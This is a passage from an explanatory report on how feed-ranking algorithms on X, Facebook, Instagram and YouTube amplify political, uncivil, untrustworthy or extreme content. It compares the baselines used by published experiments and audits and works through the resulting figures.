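| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 SD | +0.04 SD |
| Seeing investigations of Trump as unacceptable | +0.08 SD | 0.00 SD |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 SD | +0.01 SD |
| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | 0.00 SD | 0.00 SD |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD |

Switching ranking on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome in this table except partisanship, while switching it off had no significant effect on any of them. In the raw data, 25.2% of those who switched to the ranked feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The changes seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

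If the effect were symmetrical, switching ranking off should have changed the combined measure by about −0.12 SD. The researchers probably would have detected an effect that large, because the group that switched ranking off was three times the size of the group that switched it on.

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain part of the asymmetry. They could check the follows of 2,387 participants. Among participants who started with the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked feed followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. Switching ranking off had no significant effect on follows. People who leave the ranked feed apparently keep following the accounts they found there, so they continue to see many of the same posts. This could also help explain why an earlier experiment that switched off ranking on Facebook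 and Instagram found no political effects.

The researchers randomly assigned the feed people used during the experiment, but not the one they used before it. Choosing the chronological feed takes some effort, and people who had chosen it were slightly older, more often had a college degree and used X more for news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the two starting groups to make them similar in these ways. But they acknowledge that the groups may differ in ways they could not observe, such as a desire for control, which might affect both which feed people choose and how they react to it. Each experiment is therefore strong evidence about its own starting group, but comparing the two gives weaker evidence about how ranking affects any one person.

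Besides the follow network, lasting changes of opinion could also explain the asymmetry. A post that changes someone's mind may continue to have an effect even if similar posts later disappear from the feed. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of continuing to follow the same accounts.

### How seven weeks of ranking changed the baseline

Some participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. After adjusting for differences between users, the researchers estimated that the ranked feed amplified conservative posts by 20% and liberal ones by 3% relative to the same person's chronological feed. It amplified posts by political activists by 27% and entertainment by 22%, and reduced posts from news organisations by 58%. Liberal posts were still about twice as common as conservative ones in both feeds, which is unsurprising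 in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans.

These figures use the chronological feed as the baseline, as Huszár and colleagues did with their holdout group. Gauthier and colleagues could also check whether ranking had changed the baseline. At the end of the experiment, they compared the chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks on the ranked feed with those of people who had started on the chronological feed and stayed on it. The first group's chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts (9 percentage points) and 28% more posts by conservative activists (6 points).

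A 9-point increase that amounts to 60% implies a rise from about 15% of posts to about 24%. Suppose 30% of the posts in such a person's ranked feed come from conservative accounts. The amplification is 30/24 − 1, or +25%, measured against their own chronological feed, and 30/15 − 1, or +100%, measured against the chronological feed of somebody who had stayed off the ranked feed. The difference comes from accounts that people followed during those seven weeks.

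The 60% figure is uncertain because the comparison behind it uses a small group. Only 599 participants ran the extension after the experiment, and most users had started with the ranked feed. The 95% interval runs from 2.6 to 15.5 points, so the increase could be anywhere from 17% to slightly more than 100%. The researchers found no such difference between the two groups' chronological feeds before the experiment, which supports the result.

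Even the people who stayed on the chronological feed are not a neutral baseline. Many may have used the default ranked feed in earlier years, and some of their follows may have come from X's account suggestions or from posts that ranking had made popular with their friends. The experiment measures how seven more weeks of ranking changed the follow network, not how the network would look if X had never recommended anything.

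People's follows are still some guide to what they want. Gault (2026), in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, reports on a study that collected both feeds from 715 American users in September and October 2024 and asked about their values, such as tolerance and hedonism. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to reflect their stated values, while the posts that X's algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with them. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but the algorithm seemed to learn disproportionately from them, and people often replied to posts whose values they did not share.

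Comparing a user's chronological and ranked feeds is a good way to measure what ranking currently adds to the user's follows, even if an algorithm introduced some of the accounts the user may be glad to follow. The comparison works poorly for measuring how much X has contributed to an account's audience over the years, because the chronological baseline includes every follower, however the account gained them.

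### Networks and ranking in the 2022 midterms

If ranking affects what people see partly through the accounts they follow, it is hard to say whether the follow network or the algorithm matters more. In *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2026) compared the two around the 2022 US midterm elections. They created 20 sock puppet accounts but lost two to Twitter restrictions. Each account started by following one Democratic or Republican Senate candidate, then followed six more accounts twice a day. Half chose at random among accounts that their existing follows had retweeted, and the other half took Twitter's "Who to follow" suggestions. None posted, liked or retweeted anything.

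From 2 to 25 November, the researchers collected the first 50 tweets of each feed twice a day. They scored each tweet's author from −1 (left) to 1 (right) according to the influential accounts the author retweeted or belonged among. Authors shown to sock puppets with right-leaning networks scored an estimated 1.54 points further right than authors shown to sock puppets with left-leaning networks. The ranked feed shifted scores to the right by an estimated 0.12 points only.

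The follow network's effect was thus nearly 13 times as large, but the two numbers come from different comparisons. The larger one is the difference between feeds at opposite ends of the political range, where the followed accounts had average scores of −0.65 and 0.72. These averages are 1.37 points apart, so a difference of about that size in the feeds is almost inevitable. The smaller one is the difference between two ways of displaying tweets to a sock puppet whose network stays the same.

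Duskin and colleagues conclude that user preference influences what people see more than the algorithm does. But the sock puppets had no preferences, and half of them had built their networks entirely from Twitter's recommendations. In an earlier audit of "Who to follow" during the same election, Duskin and three colleagues had found that networks grown from these suggestions were less politically uniform than networks grown from other users' endorsements. So the recommender had already influenced what the later study counts as the network's effect. The result is good evidence that people who follow different accounts see very different feeds, but it only weakly supports any conclusion about why they follow those accounts.

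The study also shows that a chronological feed can misrepresent the accounts a user follows. Some accounts post more than others, so the average tweet may lean further left or right than the average followed account. Either average could serve as the baseline, and for one group the two lead to different conclusions.

| Sock puppet's network | Chronological feed against followed accounts | Ranked feed against followed accounts | Ranked feed against chronological feed |
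|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | Further left | No significant difference | Further right |
| Neutral | Further left | Further right | Further right |
| Right-leaning | Further right | Further right | Further right |

For left-leaning networks, the ranked feed seems to push users to the right if the chronological feed is the baseline. If the baseline is the average followed account, ranking mostly cancels the leftward tilt that came from some accounts posting more than others. For neutral and right-leaning networks, the ranked feed was further right than either baseline.

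The network also affected how much ranking amplified tweets related to false or misleading claims about the election. Sock puppets with right-leaning networks saw at least one such tweet in 14% of sessions on the chronological feed and 28% on the ranked one, an amplification of about 100%. The researchers found no significant difference for the other two groups.

The results for links to unreliable websites depended on the denominator. For left-leaning networks, such links appeared in 0.7% of tweets in the chronological feed and 0.1% in the ranked feed. As a share of all links, they rose from 3.8% to 9.0%. Both changes happened because the ranked feed contained very few links of any kind (157 compared with 2,412). Neutral networks showed the same pattern, while for right-leaning networks the share among links hardly changed. The share of tweets better measures how often someone sees a link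 to an unreliable website, while the share of links helps show whether ranking selects against such websites or against links in general.

### Agents that differ in one attribute

Morosini and colleagues ran their audit on X two years later, between 5 and 28 November 2024. They wrote 14 personas based on census data and a survey of American political types, and gave each persona to 80 accounts. Before the experiment, GPT-4o chose accounts from X's suggestions for each agent to follow. Each agent then had four sessions a day on the ranked feed and four on the chronological feed. In each session, it could like posts, follow their authors, read replies or do nothing.

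The first comparison is between the ranked and chronological feeds of the same account. Across all agents, the ranked feed amplified toxic posts by 39%, polarising posts by 32% and right-leaning posts by 23%, with no significant effect on left-leaning posts. Toxic posts made up only 3.9% of the chronological feed, so a 39% increase means about 1.5 more in every hundred posts. The ranked feed amplified toxic posts by 80% for left-leaning agents but not significantly for right-leaning agents. It amplified right-leaning posts about equally for both groups, and reduced left-leaning posts by 17% for right-leaning agents.

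The agents chose their first follows from a list X supplied, and they could follow more accounts while browsing the ranked feed. Right-leaning posts were already 2.3 times as common as left-leaning ones in their chronological feeds, and about 3 times as common in the ranked feed. The amplification figures describe the increase from 2.3 to 3. The initial imbalance may come from X's suggestions, the agents' choices or what people were posting after Trump's victory, and comparing the feeds can't distinguish between these explanations.

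The second comparison tests whether a user's apparent age, gender or location affects the feed X shows them. For each persona, 20 accounts were the reference group. Three other groups of 20 had the same written instructions, but each differed from the reference group in one attribute: the birth date given at registration, a display name that suggested another gender, or an internet address in a different place. Real people of different ages also like and follow different things, so comparing their feeds mixes X's response to their age with its response to their behaviour. Here, the same instructions govern behaviour in both groups.

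The agent's actions can still differ between accounts, even though its rule is fixed. If X shows different posts to an account with a later birth date, the agent may like different posts, which will influence what X shows next. The comparison includes this feedback, so it measures the total effect of changing one visible attribute for a user who follows a fixed rule. It doesn't measure how the feeds of actual young and old people differ.

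Morosini and colleagues calculated the effect as the change in the gap between the two feeds, in percentage points. Suppose toxic posts make up 5% of the ranked feed and 4% of the chronological feed for a persona aged 25, and 7% and 5% for the same persona with a stated age of 55. The gap grows from 1 point to 2, so the estimated effect of age is +1 point, although the toxic share of the ranked feed rose by 2 points. If X had suggested more toxic accounts to the older persona, the resulting increase in toxic posts would appear in both feeds, and the subtraction would remove it. Even this experiment therefore leaves out some of X's influence on the follow network.

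Averaged across all personas, changing an attribute had little effect. Two of the 18 estimates were significant at the 5% level, and neither remained so after a correction for the number of tests. There was more evidence of effects within individual personas. These effects went in different directions, so they could cancel out in the average. Of the 252 estimates for a particular persona, attribute and outcome, 26 were significant, where chance alone would produce about 13. Tests that combined the personas also rejected the hypothesis that the attributes had no effect for any persona. The researchers treat these results as exploratory because each group had only 20 new accounts. Gender may also have shown no clear average effect because X did not infer it from the display names.

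### X's feeds in 2026

All of these studies used the "Following" tab as the baseline when it showed posts in chronological or nearly chronological order. NDTV's *Elon Musk Launches 'Following' Feed On X* reports that Grok, the AI system built into X, now ranks the posts in that tab, and that Musk said a chronological view remained available. According to Social Media Today, the new order depends on predicted engagement and relevance, so neither tab is chronological by default. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in February that its writer, using an Android phone, could not find the option to switch back to chronological order.

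An auditor who repeats an older study by comparing the default "For you" and "Following" tabs will now compare one ranked feed with another. Suppose 15% of posts are hostile in "For you", 13% in the ranked "Following" tab, and 10% in a chronological feed. Amplification is +15% relative to the ranked "Following" tab and +50% relative to the chronological feed. A series of such audits would therefore show amplification falling only because the baseline had changed.

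The "For you" feed has changed as well. In July, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals* that X had changed its code to favour posts from people who follow each other, which gives the follow network more weight in ranking. Two days later, MediaPost (2026) described a fix for a fault that may have filled the main feed with posts from accounts users did not follow. In October, Musk announced changes intended to make recommendations depend less on likes, reposts and replies, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. Figures from 2022 to 2024 are therefore a poor guide to the size of any amplification today.

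*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) seems to be the closest thing to an audit of the present system. Bekavac and Mayer examined the version of the code that X released in 2025, which has about 615,000 lines. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back to the components and data behind it. In 13 places, they could trace no further because X had not published a model, service, list or setting. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect, and the integration of Grok had made inspection harder. The study identifies the missing information but does not measure what the feed amplifies.

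One of the missing settings determines how strongly the ranking favors accounts the user follows. By default, the published code multiplies the score of a post from an account the user does not follow by 0.75, but X can replace this number in the running system without changing the code. If a post from an account the user does not follow scores 0.12 and a post from a followed account scores 0.10, the default lowers the first score to 0.09, and the followed account's post ranks higher. A multiplier of 0.9 would lower the first score only to 0.108, so the post from the account the user does not follow would rank higher.

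## Untrustworthy news on Facebook and Instagram

On Twitter and X, ranked feeds had a higher share of hostile posts than chronological feeds. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment on Facebook and Instagram with Meta, which owns both platforms, published as *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* Uncivil posts were more common in Facebook's ranked feed, but posts from untrustworthy sources were more common in the chronological feed. Critics later pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm around the same time, so the experiment did not test the usual ranked feed.

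### The same posts in a different order

*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) says that Meta recruited adult Americans in August 2020 through survey invitations at the top of their feeds. From 24 September to 23 December, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first, while the control group kept the ranked feed. The researchers weighted the results by characteristics such as political leaning and number of friends to better represent each platform's users.

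At that time, a Facebook feed contained only ads and posts from the user's friends and from the accounts, Pages and Groups the user followed (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024, *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*). Both feeds therefore drew on the same supply of posts, whereas Twitter's ranked feed added posts from accounts the user didn't follow. The order of posts still affects what people see, because few scroll to the end.

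The project's summary, Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released*, reports how feeds changed when ranking was switched off. The table instead uses the chronological feed as the baseline. For example, untrustworthy content on Facebook rose by 68.8% without ranking, so its amplification by ranking is 1/1.688 − 1, or −41%.

| Content | Ranked feed | Chronological feed | Amplification |
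|---|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy sources, Facebook | 2.6% | 4.4% | −41% |
| Political content, Facebook | 13.5% | 15.6% | −13% |
| Uncivil content, Facebook | 3.2% | 1.8% | +75% |
| Untrustworthy sources, Instagram | 1.3% | 1.6% | −18% |
| Political content, Instagram | 5.3% | 5.6% | −5% |

Uncivil posts made up about 1.6% of Instagram feeds, and switching to chronological order did not reduce them.

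The definition of "untrustworthy" may explain part of the result. In this project, a source counted as untrustworthy once Meta's fact-checking partners had rated at least two of its posts false. Facebook's ranking used a similar rule, reducing the visibility of any Page that had received two such ratings within 90 days and any Group that had received three. This penalty lowered a ranking score, so it had no effect on a feed sorted by time. The ranked feed may therefore have contained less untrustworthy content because Meta penalised many of these sources, not because its engagement predictions ranked them lower.

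The definition also misses most false posts. González-Bailón and colleagues studied about 114,000 widely shared Facebook posts that fact-checkers had rated false. Ordinary users had started 89% of them, and only about 16,000 counted as coming from an untrustworthy source. We can therefore learn little from the experiment's figures for untrustworthy sources about whether ranking amplified falsehoods that came from friends.

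Another experiment in the project kept the ranked feed but removed all reshared posts, which reduced untrustworthy content by 30.6%. Compared with that baseline, the standard ranked feed amplified untrustworthy content by 1/0.694 − 1, or +44%. The same feed therefore has an amplification of −41% or +44%, depending on the baseline. The −41% figure is relevant to a proposal to ban ranking, and the +44% figure to a proposal to remove the reshare button.

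Neither platform's chronological feed had a significant effect on dislike of the other party, disagreement over policy, political knowledge or participation. Three months may have been too short to change these, and ranked feeds still influenced what participants' friends shared. Participants also kept the accounts they already followed, which may have preserved some effects of earlier ranking, as the experiment on X suggests.

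### Share and total exposure

The share of posts that come from untrustworthy sources does not measure how many such posts people saw. Suppose a user views 1,000 posts in a ranked feed, of which 2.0% come from untrustworthy sources. In a chronological feed, the user finds less of interest and views only 500 posts, of which 3.4% come from untrustworthy sources. The share is 70% higher in the chronological feed, but the user sees 17 such posts instead of 20.

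Participants did spend less time on Facebook when it was in chronological order. The control group spent 73% more time there than the average American user, and the chronological group spent 37% more. The chronological group's time was therefore 1.37/1.73, or 79%, of the control group's. (Iyer's primer gives the reduction as 73%, but that number compares the control group with the average user.)

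The project's summary doesn't report how many posts each group viewed, so total exposure has to be estimated from time spent. If both groups viewed the same number of posts per minute, the control group saw 1.26 times as many posts as the chronological group. Multiplying the ratio of shares by 1.26 gives the ratio of totals.

| Content on Facebook | Amplification of share | Estimated amplification of total |
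|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy sources | −41% | −25% |
| Political content | −13% | +10% |
| Uncivil content | +75% | +120% |

Ranking made political content a smaller part of the feed, but people probably saw more of it in total because they stayed longer. Unlike in the invented example, ranking reduced both the share of posts from untrustworthy sources and the number people saw. The chronological group would have had to view 41% fewer posts than the control group to see the same number from untrustworthy sources, but its time on Facebook fell by only 21%.

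These are rough estimates. People may scroll faster through a feed that interests them less, so estimates based on time spent may undercount the posts the chronological group saw. Total exposure on Facebook also leaves out what people do elsewhere. Iyer reports that participants with a chronological feed spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube, and what they watched there could have been better or worse than what they missed.

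### The emergency changes

Around the election, Meta introduced temporary measures known as "break the glass" measures. One of them, the "virality circuit breaker", was meant to slow the spread of misinformation. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, object that Guess and colleagues did not report these measures, which changed the control group's feed. Readers could therefore conclude that Facebook's normal ranking protects users from misinformation, when the study had partly measured an exceptional version of that ranking.

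Bagchi and colleagues estimated the effect of the changes using a separate Meta dataset, which records views of links that users had shared at least 100 times. They classified over a thousand news outlets as trustworthy or untrustworthy using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses the accuracy of news sources. Between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021, the untrustworthy share of news views was about 24% lower than in the months before and after. Ratings from another service, NewsGuard, gave similar results.

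If the changes had lowered the ranked feed's untrustworthy share by the estimated 24% for the whole experiment, the usual share would have been 2.6/0.76, or 3.4%, against 4.4% in the chronological feed, which is an amplification of −22%. But 3 November was 40 days into the 91-day experiment. If the changes affected only the remaining 51 days, the usual share would have been about 3.0%, and amplification −32%. So the changes could explain a considerable part of the −41%, as Bagchi and colleagues say, but on these figures the ranked feed would still have contained less untrustworthy content than the chronological one.

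This calculation assumes that the changes affected only the ranked feed. But a measure that discourages resharing false posts reduces the copies in everybody's feed, including chronological ones. If the untrustworthy share fell by the same proportion in both feeds, the ratio between them would not change, and the −41% would be right for normal times too.

The 24% is also uncertain. Bagchi and colleagues note that they measured untrustworthy content differently from the experiment, that the periods do not match exactly, and that a surge of false stories around the election may have affected their estimate. Some of the measures also started before 3 November. González-Bailón and colleagues use public reports to date the first period of intense intervention from 9 October to 10 December. The number of widely shared false posts fell by about 90% between July and December, compared with 30% for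 all widely shared posts, and was already close to zero just before election day. A comparison that treats October as normal could therefore underestimate the measures' effect.

Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results, but that is true of any such experiment and would not have told readers that the system changed during this one. A later critique, *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, says that none of the project's original publications explicitly mentioned the measures. According to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, the editor in chief of *Science*, which published the experiment, decided that no correction was needed but that readers should know about the concerns. Meta responded that it had been transparent with the researchers about what it was doing at the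 time.

The researchers' own later account is less favourable to Meta. In a 2024 study, González-Bailón and colleagues, including Guess and Malhotra, discuss the measures at length and report that the academic authors asked Meta for more details but did not get them. As far as they could tell, Facebook's ordinary ranking rules did not change much during the election, and the measures were additional moderation decisions. If they are right, the measures may have affected both feeds, and the comparison between them would be more robust than Bagchi and colleagues suggest. But nobody outside Meta can check this without knowing what each measure did and when.

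The random assignment still makes the comparison valid for the feeds that participants had that autumn, but the changes make it uncertain whether the comparison applies to other periods. Estimating amplification separately for each week would help, because it would reveal a sudden change in early November or mid-October. Bagchi and colleagues also point out that the researchers had to register their plans in advance, while Meta did not have to announce changes to its algorithm, so a company could conceivably improve its feed while it knows that researchers are studying it.

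The same problem affects a more recent study from the project, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), which cut participants' exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% over several months and found no measurable effect on their attitudes. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu notes in a UTS commentary, *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), that the emergency measures had already reduced such content in the control group's feeds. In April 2025, Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States, which removed both the ratings that defined untrustworthy sources and the penalties based on them. The 2020 figures are therefore a poor guide to Facebook's feed today.

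### From what friends share to what users click

Researchers can also follow content through the stages of a single feed, from what a user's friends share, to what the user sees, to what the user clicks. Bakshy, Adamic and Messing (2015) did this at Facebook in *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook*. They examined about 226,000 news articles on politics, world affairs and the economy that people had shared between July 2014 and January 2015. They counted an article as cross-cutting if most of the people who shared it were on the other side politically from the user.

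| Stage | Cross-cutting share, liberals | Cross-cutting share, conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by random users | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by friends | 23% | 34% |
| Seen in the feed | 22% | 33% |
| Clicked | 20% | 29% |

For liberals, the feed's amplification of cross-cutting news was −51% relative to what random users shared and −4% relative to what their friends shared. The cross-cutting share fell by 25 percentage points between random sharing and clicks, but only one of those points was lost between friends' posts and the feed, so ranking accounts for at most 4% of the decline. If the comparison starts with friends' posts, the decline is three points, and ranking accounts for up to a third of it. For conservatives, the corresponding figures are 9% when starting from random sharing and 20% when starting from friends' posts. These fractions are approximate because the shares are rounded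 to whole points, but changing the starting point has a much larger effect than any rounding error.

Bakshy and colleagues concluded that people's friends and their own choices mattered more than ranking. This conclusion treats the network of friends as something users built themselves, although Facebook also suggests friends. Messing later accepted this criticism. The step from friends' posts to the feed also depends on how far people scroll, not just on the algorithm. The study covered only people who stated a political position on their profile. *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* reports that these people were more active on Facebook than other users and more likely to be men.

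*Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (2023), a study led by González-Bailón and Lazer, repeated the comparison by stage for the 2020 election, using a segregation index and data on 208 million users. For each website, the researchers calculated the proportion of the audience that was conservative. They averaged this proportion over the websites that conservatives saw, did the same for liberals, and subtracted one average from the other. The index is 0 if both sides see the same websites and 1 if they have none in common. It was about 0.35 for websites that people saw in their feeds, lower for those they could have seen, and higher for those they clicked, liked or shared. The researchers concluded that both the algorithm and users' behaviour increased segregation.

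Messing (2023) argues in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* that the increase between the first two stages disappears when segregation is measured by story. Suppose, for example, that every conservative could see the same two stories, a YouTube video and an article on a conservative website, while every liberal could see a different YouTube video and an article on a liberal website. No story is available to both sides, so segregation by story is 1. But YouTube as a whole has an evenly mixed audience. The websites available to conservatives therefore have audiences that are 75% conservative on average, compared with 25% for those available to liberals, so segregation by website is 0.5. If ranking hides the videos, segregation by website rises to 1, although what each side sees is no more one-sided than before.

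Messing suggests that Facebook may have ranked links to mixed sites such as YouTube and Reddit lower, but has not tested this. The story-level result also combines a slight rise in segregation for links that users and Pages posted with a fall for links posted in Groups.

The chronological experiment also tests whether ranking isolates people politically. Like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of posts in the ranked feed and 48.1% in the chronological one, while cross-cutting sources supplied 20.7% and 18.7%. Ranking amplified both, by 12% and 11%, and reduced the share from sources with no clear leaning. Excluding sources with no clear leaning, cross-cutting sources supplied about 28% of posts in both feeds. These figures cover all posts, including non-political ones. For political posts alone, Messing reports from the experiment's supplement that the ranked feed showed people less from like-minded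 sources than the chronological feed did.

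## Extreme videos on YouTube

A chronological list of every upload would be useless as a baseline on YouTube, so researchers studying whether the site amplifies extreme videos have had to use others. These include an account's recommendations from a week earlier, the recommendations of accounts with a different history, the channels viewers already subscribe to, and the videos real users went on to choose.

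### Before and after watching far-right videos

In *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* (2021), Whittaker, Looney and colleagues set up three YouTube accounts and subscribed each to the same ten far-right and ten apolitical channels. For a week, they only opened each account's homepage twice a day to record its recommendations. They then used one account to watch mostly far-right videos and another to watch mostly apolitical ones, and left the third idle. They labelled a video extreme if it justified violence or starkly dehumanised a group, and fringe if it was radical without justifying violence. Of the 1,443 recommendations collected, 6% were extreme and 28% were fringe.

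YouTube was twice as likely to recommend extreme videos to the far-right account, and 1.39 times as likely to recommend fringe ones. It also placed extreme videos higher than moderate ones on that account's homepage, at a median position of 5 compared with 10. It was 2.96 times less likely to recommend extreme videos to the apolitical account, and 3.23 times less likely to do so for the idle one.

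These ratios presumably compare the two weeks, since the research question was whether extreme content increased after the accounts began to behave differently. If so, the far-right account had an amplification of +100% relative to its own first week. But extreme recommendations to the idle account fell by 69%, even though it did nothing. Either YouTube changed between the two weeks or the numbers are too small to be stable. If the far-right account would otherwise have seen the same fall, its amplification was 2 × 3.23 − 1, or +546%. With only one account in each condition, it is hard to tell which figure is more accurate.

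The same design on Reddit showed no significant effect. However, only 30 of the 2,100 Reddit posts were extreme, or about five per account per week, and an increase from five to ten could easily happen by chance. Gab, a small network popular with the far right, lets users choose between feeds called "Popular", "Controversial" and "Latest", so the researchers could use the chronological "Latest" feed as a baseline. None of the three feeds significantly favoured extreme posts, although "Popular" ranked fringe posts above moderate ones. Technical problems at Gab limited this test to five sessions.

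### Accounts trained on partisan videos

In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) compared accounts with different histories on a much larger scale. They trained 100,000 sock puppets by having each watch 100 random videos from one of five categories, ranging from very left to very right. They then recorded each puppet's homepage and had it follow 20 "up next" recommendations in a row.

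To classify a video, the researchers looked at the Twitter users who had shared it and counted how many well-known left-wing (L) and right-wing (R) accounts those users followed:

slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

If the people who shared a video follow 30 right-wing accounts and 10 left-wing ones, its slant is 0.5. A video counts as very right if its slant is 0.6 or higher.

Puppets trained on very-right videos were shown a very-right video as the first homepage recommendation in 65.5% of cases. Haroon and colleagues used the centre puppets as a reference group, but their data also allow other comparisons.

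| Baseline | Very-right share | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| First recommendation to very-left puppets | 6.6% | +892% |
| First recommendation to centre puppets | 24.1% | +172% |
| Videos the very-right puppets had watched | 100% | −35% |

The comparisons with other puppets show that YouTube adapts strongly to what an account has watched. But the homepage was less one-sided than the puppets' own viewing history. Even very-right puppets got some left-leaning recommendations.

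Haroon and colleagues divided the share of very-right videos at each step of the recommendation trail by the share among the starting videos. For very-right puppets, this ratio was 1.7 at the first step and 1.37 at the twentieth, which they describe as a 37% increase for users who keep watching. But they had picked the starting videos at random. With the first recommendation as the baseline, the very-right share at the twentieth step was 19% lower (1.37/1.7 − 1). Most of the increase came from replacing a random video with a personalised one, although the researchers saw signs that the share was rising again at the end of the trail. For very-left puppets, the share of very-left videos hardly changed along the trail.

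The very-right videos recommended to very-right puppets also became slightly more extreme. Their average slant rose from 0.77 to 0.79, which the researchers considered too small to matter. They were more concerned about 4,150 channels that earlier studies had classified as radical, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic. These channels' share of recommendations rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, then declined.

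About 36% of the puppets met at least one of these channels. A long trail of recommendations can produce a figure this high even from such a small share. Someone who accepts 20 recommendations in a row, each with a 2% chance of coming from a problematic channel, has a 33% chance of meeting at least one (1 − 0.98²⁰). The 36% figure describes the risk for a viewer who always accepts the next video, as the puppets did. The researchers acknowledge that they had no data on how real users respond to recommendations.

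*YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, reported more alarmingly that YouTube directs users to "increasingly radical content". It also used 100,000 puppets and the same number of videos, and its estimates of the increase in slant were only slightly larger (from 0.78 to 0.83 on the right). The two versions differ mainly in how the researchers judged an increase of a few hundredths on a scale from −1 to +1.

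Researchers also disagree about which side YouTube favours. The 2023 version suggests a right-wing bias, partly because 44% of the first recommendations to centre puppets leaned right or very right. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* concludes the opposite. It used 360 bots, each with a new Google account, while Haroon's puppets were not logged in and YouTube could recognise them only by cookies. The two studies also classified videos differently, so the contradiction may come from their methods as well as from changes at YouTube.

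### How real viewers reach extremist channels

*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) studied people instead of puppets. Between July and December 2020, a browser extension recorded the YouTube videos that 1,181 Americans watched and the recommendations shown beside those videos. The study used lists from academics, journalists and advocacy groups to identify 290 extremist channels, such as those of white supremacists, and 322 "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as marginalised opinions. The most prominent of the alternative channels was Joe Rogan's.

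Only 15% of participants watched any video from an alternative channel, and 6% watched one from an extremist channel. On extremist channels, 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the viewing time. People who subscribed to at least one channel of the same type accounted for 93% of video views on alternative channels and 85% on extremist channels.

Critics of YouTube often say that its recommendations lead people down a "rabbit hole" of increasingly extreme videos. Chen and colleagues tested this claim with four conditions, each of which narrows the previous count.

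| Condition | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The new channel was of a more extreme type | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The viewer subscribed to no channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

The last two conditions make existing subscriptions the baseline, so the test counts only what recommendations add to them. As with follows on X, earlier recommendations may have led to some of these subscriptions, which is one reason Chen and colleagues call their results a lower bound. They also note that even 0.01% of visits could affect many people on a platform as large as YouTube.

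Links from other websites, search engines or email preceded 52% of participants' views of alternative channels and 47% of their views of extremist ones. The baseline is the share for ordinary videos, which was 41%, so outside links were only moderately more important for alternative and extremist channels.

The recordings also distinguish what YouTube recommended from what people chose. When participants were watching an extremist video, 54% of the recommendations next to it led to alternative or extremist channels, as did 74% of the recommendations they followed. YouTube often recommended such videos to people who were already watching them, and these people chose them more often than they would have by picking recommendations at random.

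The timing of the study matters because YouTube announced in January 2019 that it would recommend fewer videos that come close to breaking its rules. It later said that watch time from such recommendations had halved, but Chen and colleagues say nobody had independently checked that figure. Whittaker and colleagues collected their data in January and February 2019, as these changes were beginning, so their results may describe a recommender that no longer existed by 2020. People the older system had already radicalised would appear in the 2020 data as subscribers with strong preferences.

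### Bots that share a user's history

Hosseinmardi and colleagues argue that neither method can isolate the recommender's effect. Recordings of real viewers show what people watched, but not what they would have watched otherwise. Sock puppets show what YouTube recommends to an invented viewer, but not whether a real person with the same history would have chosen something more extreme. Their "counterfactual bots" combine the two approaches in four steps:

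1. The researchers take 120 consecutive videos that one real person watched, from the browsing records of 87,988 Americans.
2. Four bots, each logged in to an account with an empty history, watch the first 60 videos in the same order. YouTube now has the same viewing history for all four.
3. One bot, the control, watches the remaining 60 videos that the person chose. The others stop imitating the person and follow a fixed rule. One always takes the top video in the sidebar, one takes a random video from the sidebar, and one takes a random video from the homepage.
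4. The researchers give each video the political score of its channel and calculate

gap = average score of the control − average score of the rule-following bot

Suppose the control bot for a right-wing viewer averages a score of 0.20 and the bot that follows the sidebar averages 0.12. The gap of 0.08 means that accepting every top recommendation led to less partisan videos than the viewer's own choices did. If the sidebar bot had averaged 0.25, the gap would be −0.05, and the recommender would have amplified partisanship relative to this baseline. The bots' histories are identical up to the sixtieth video, so differences in earlier viewing cannot explain the gap.

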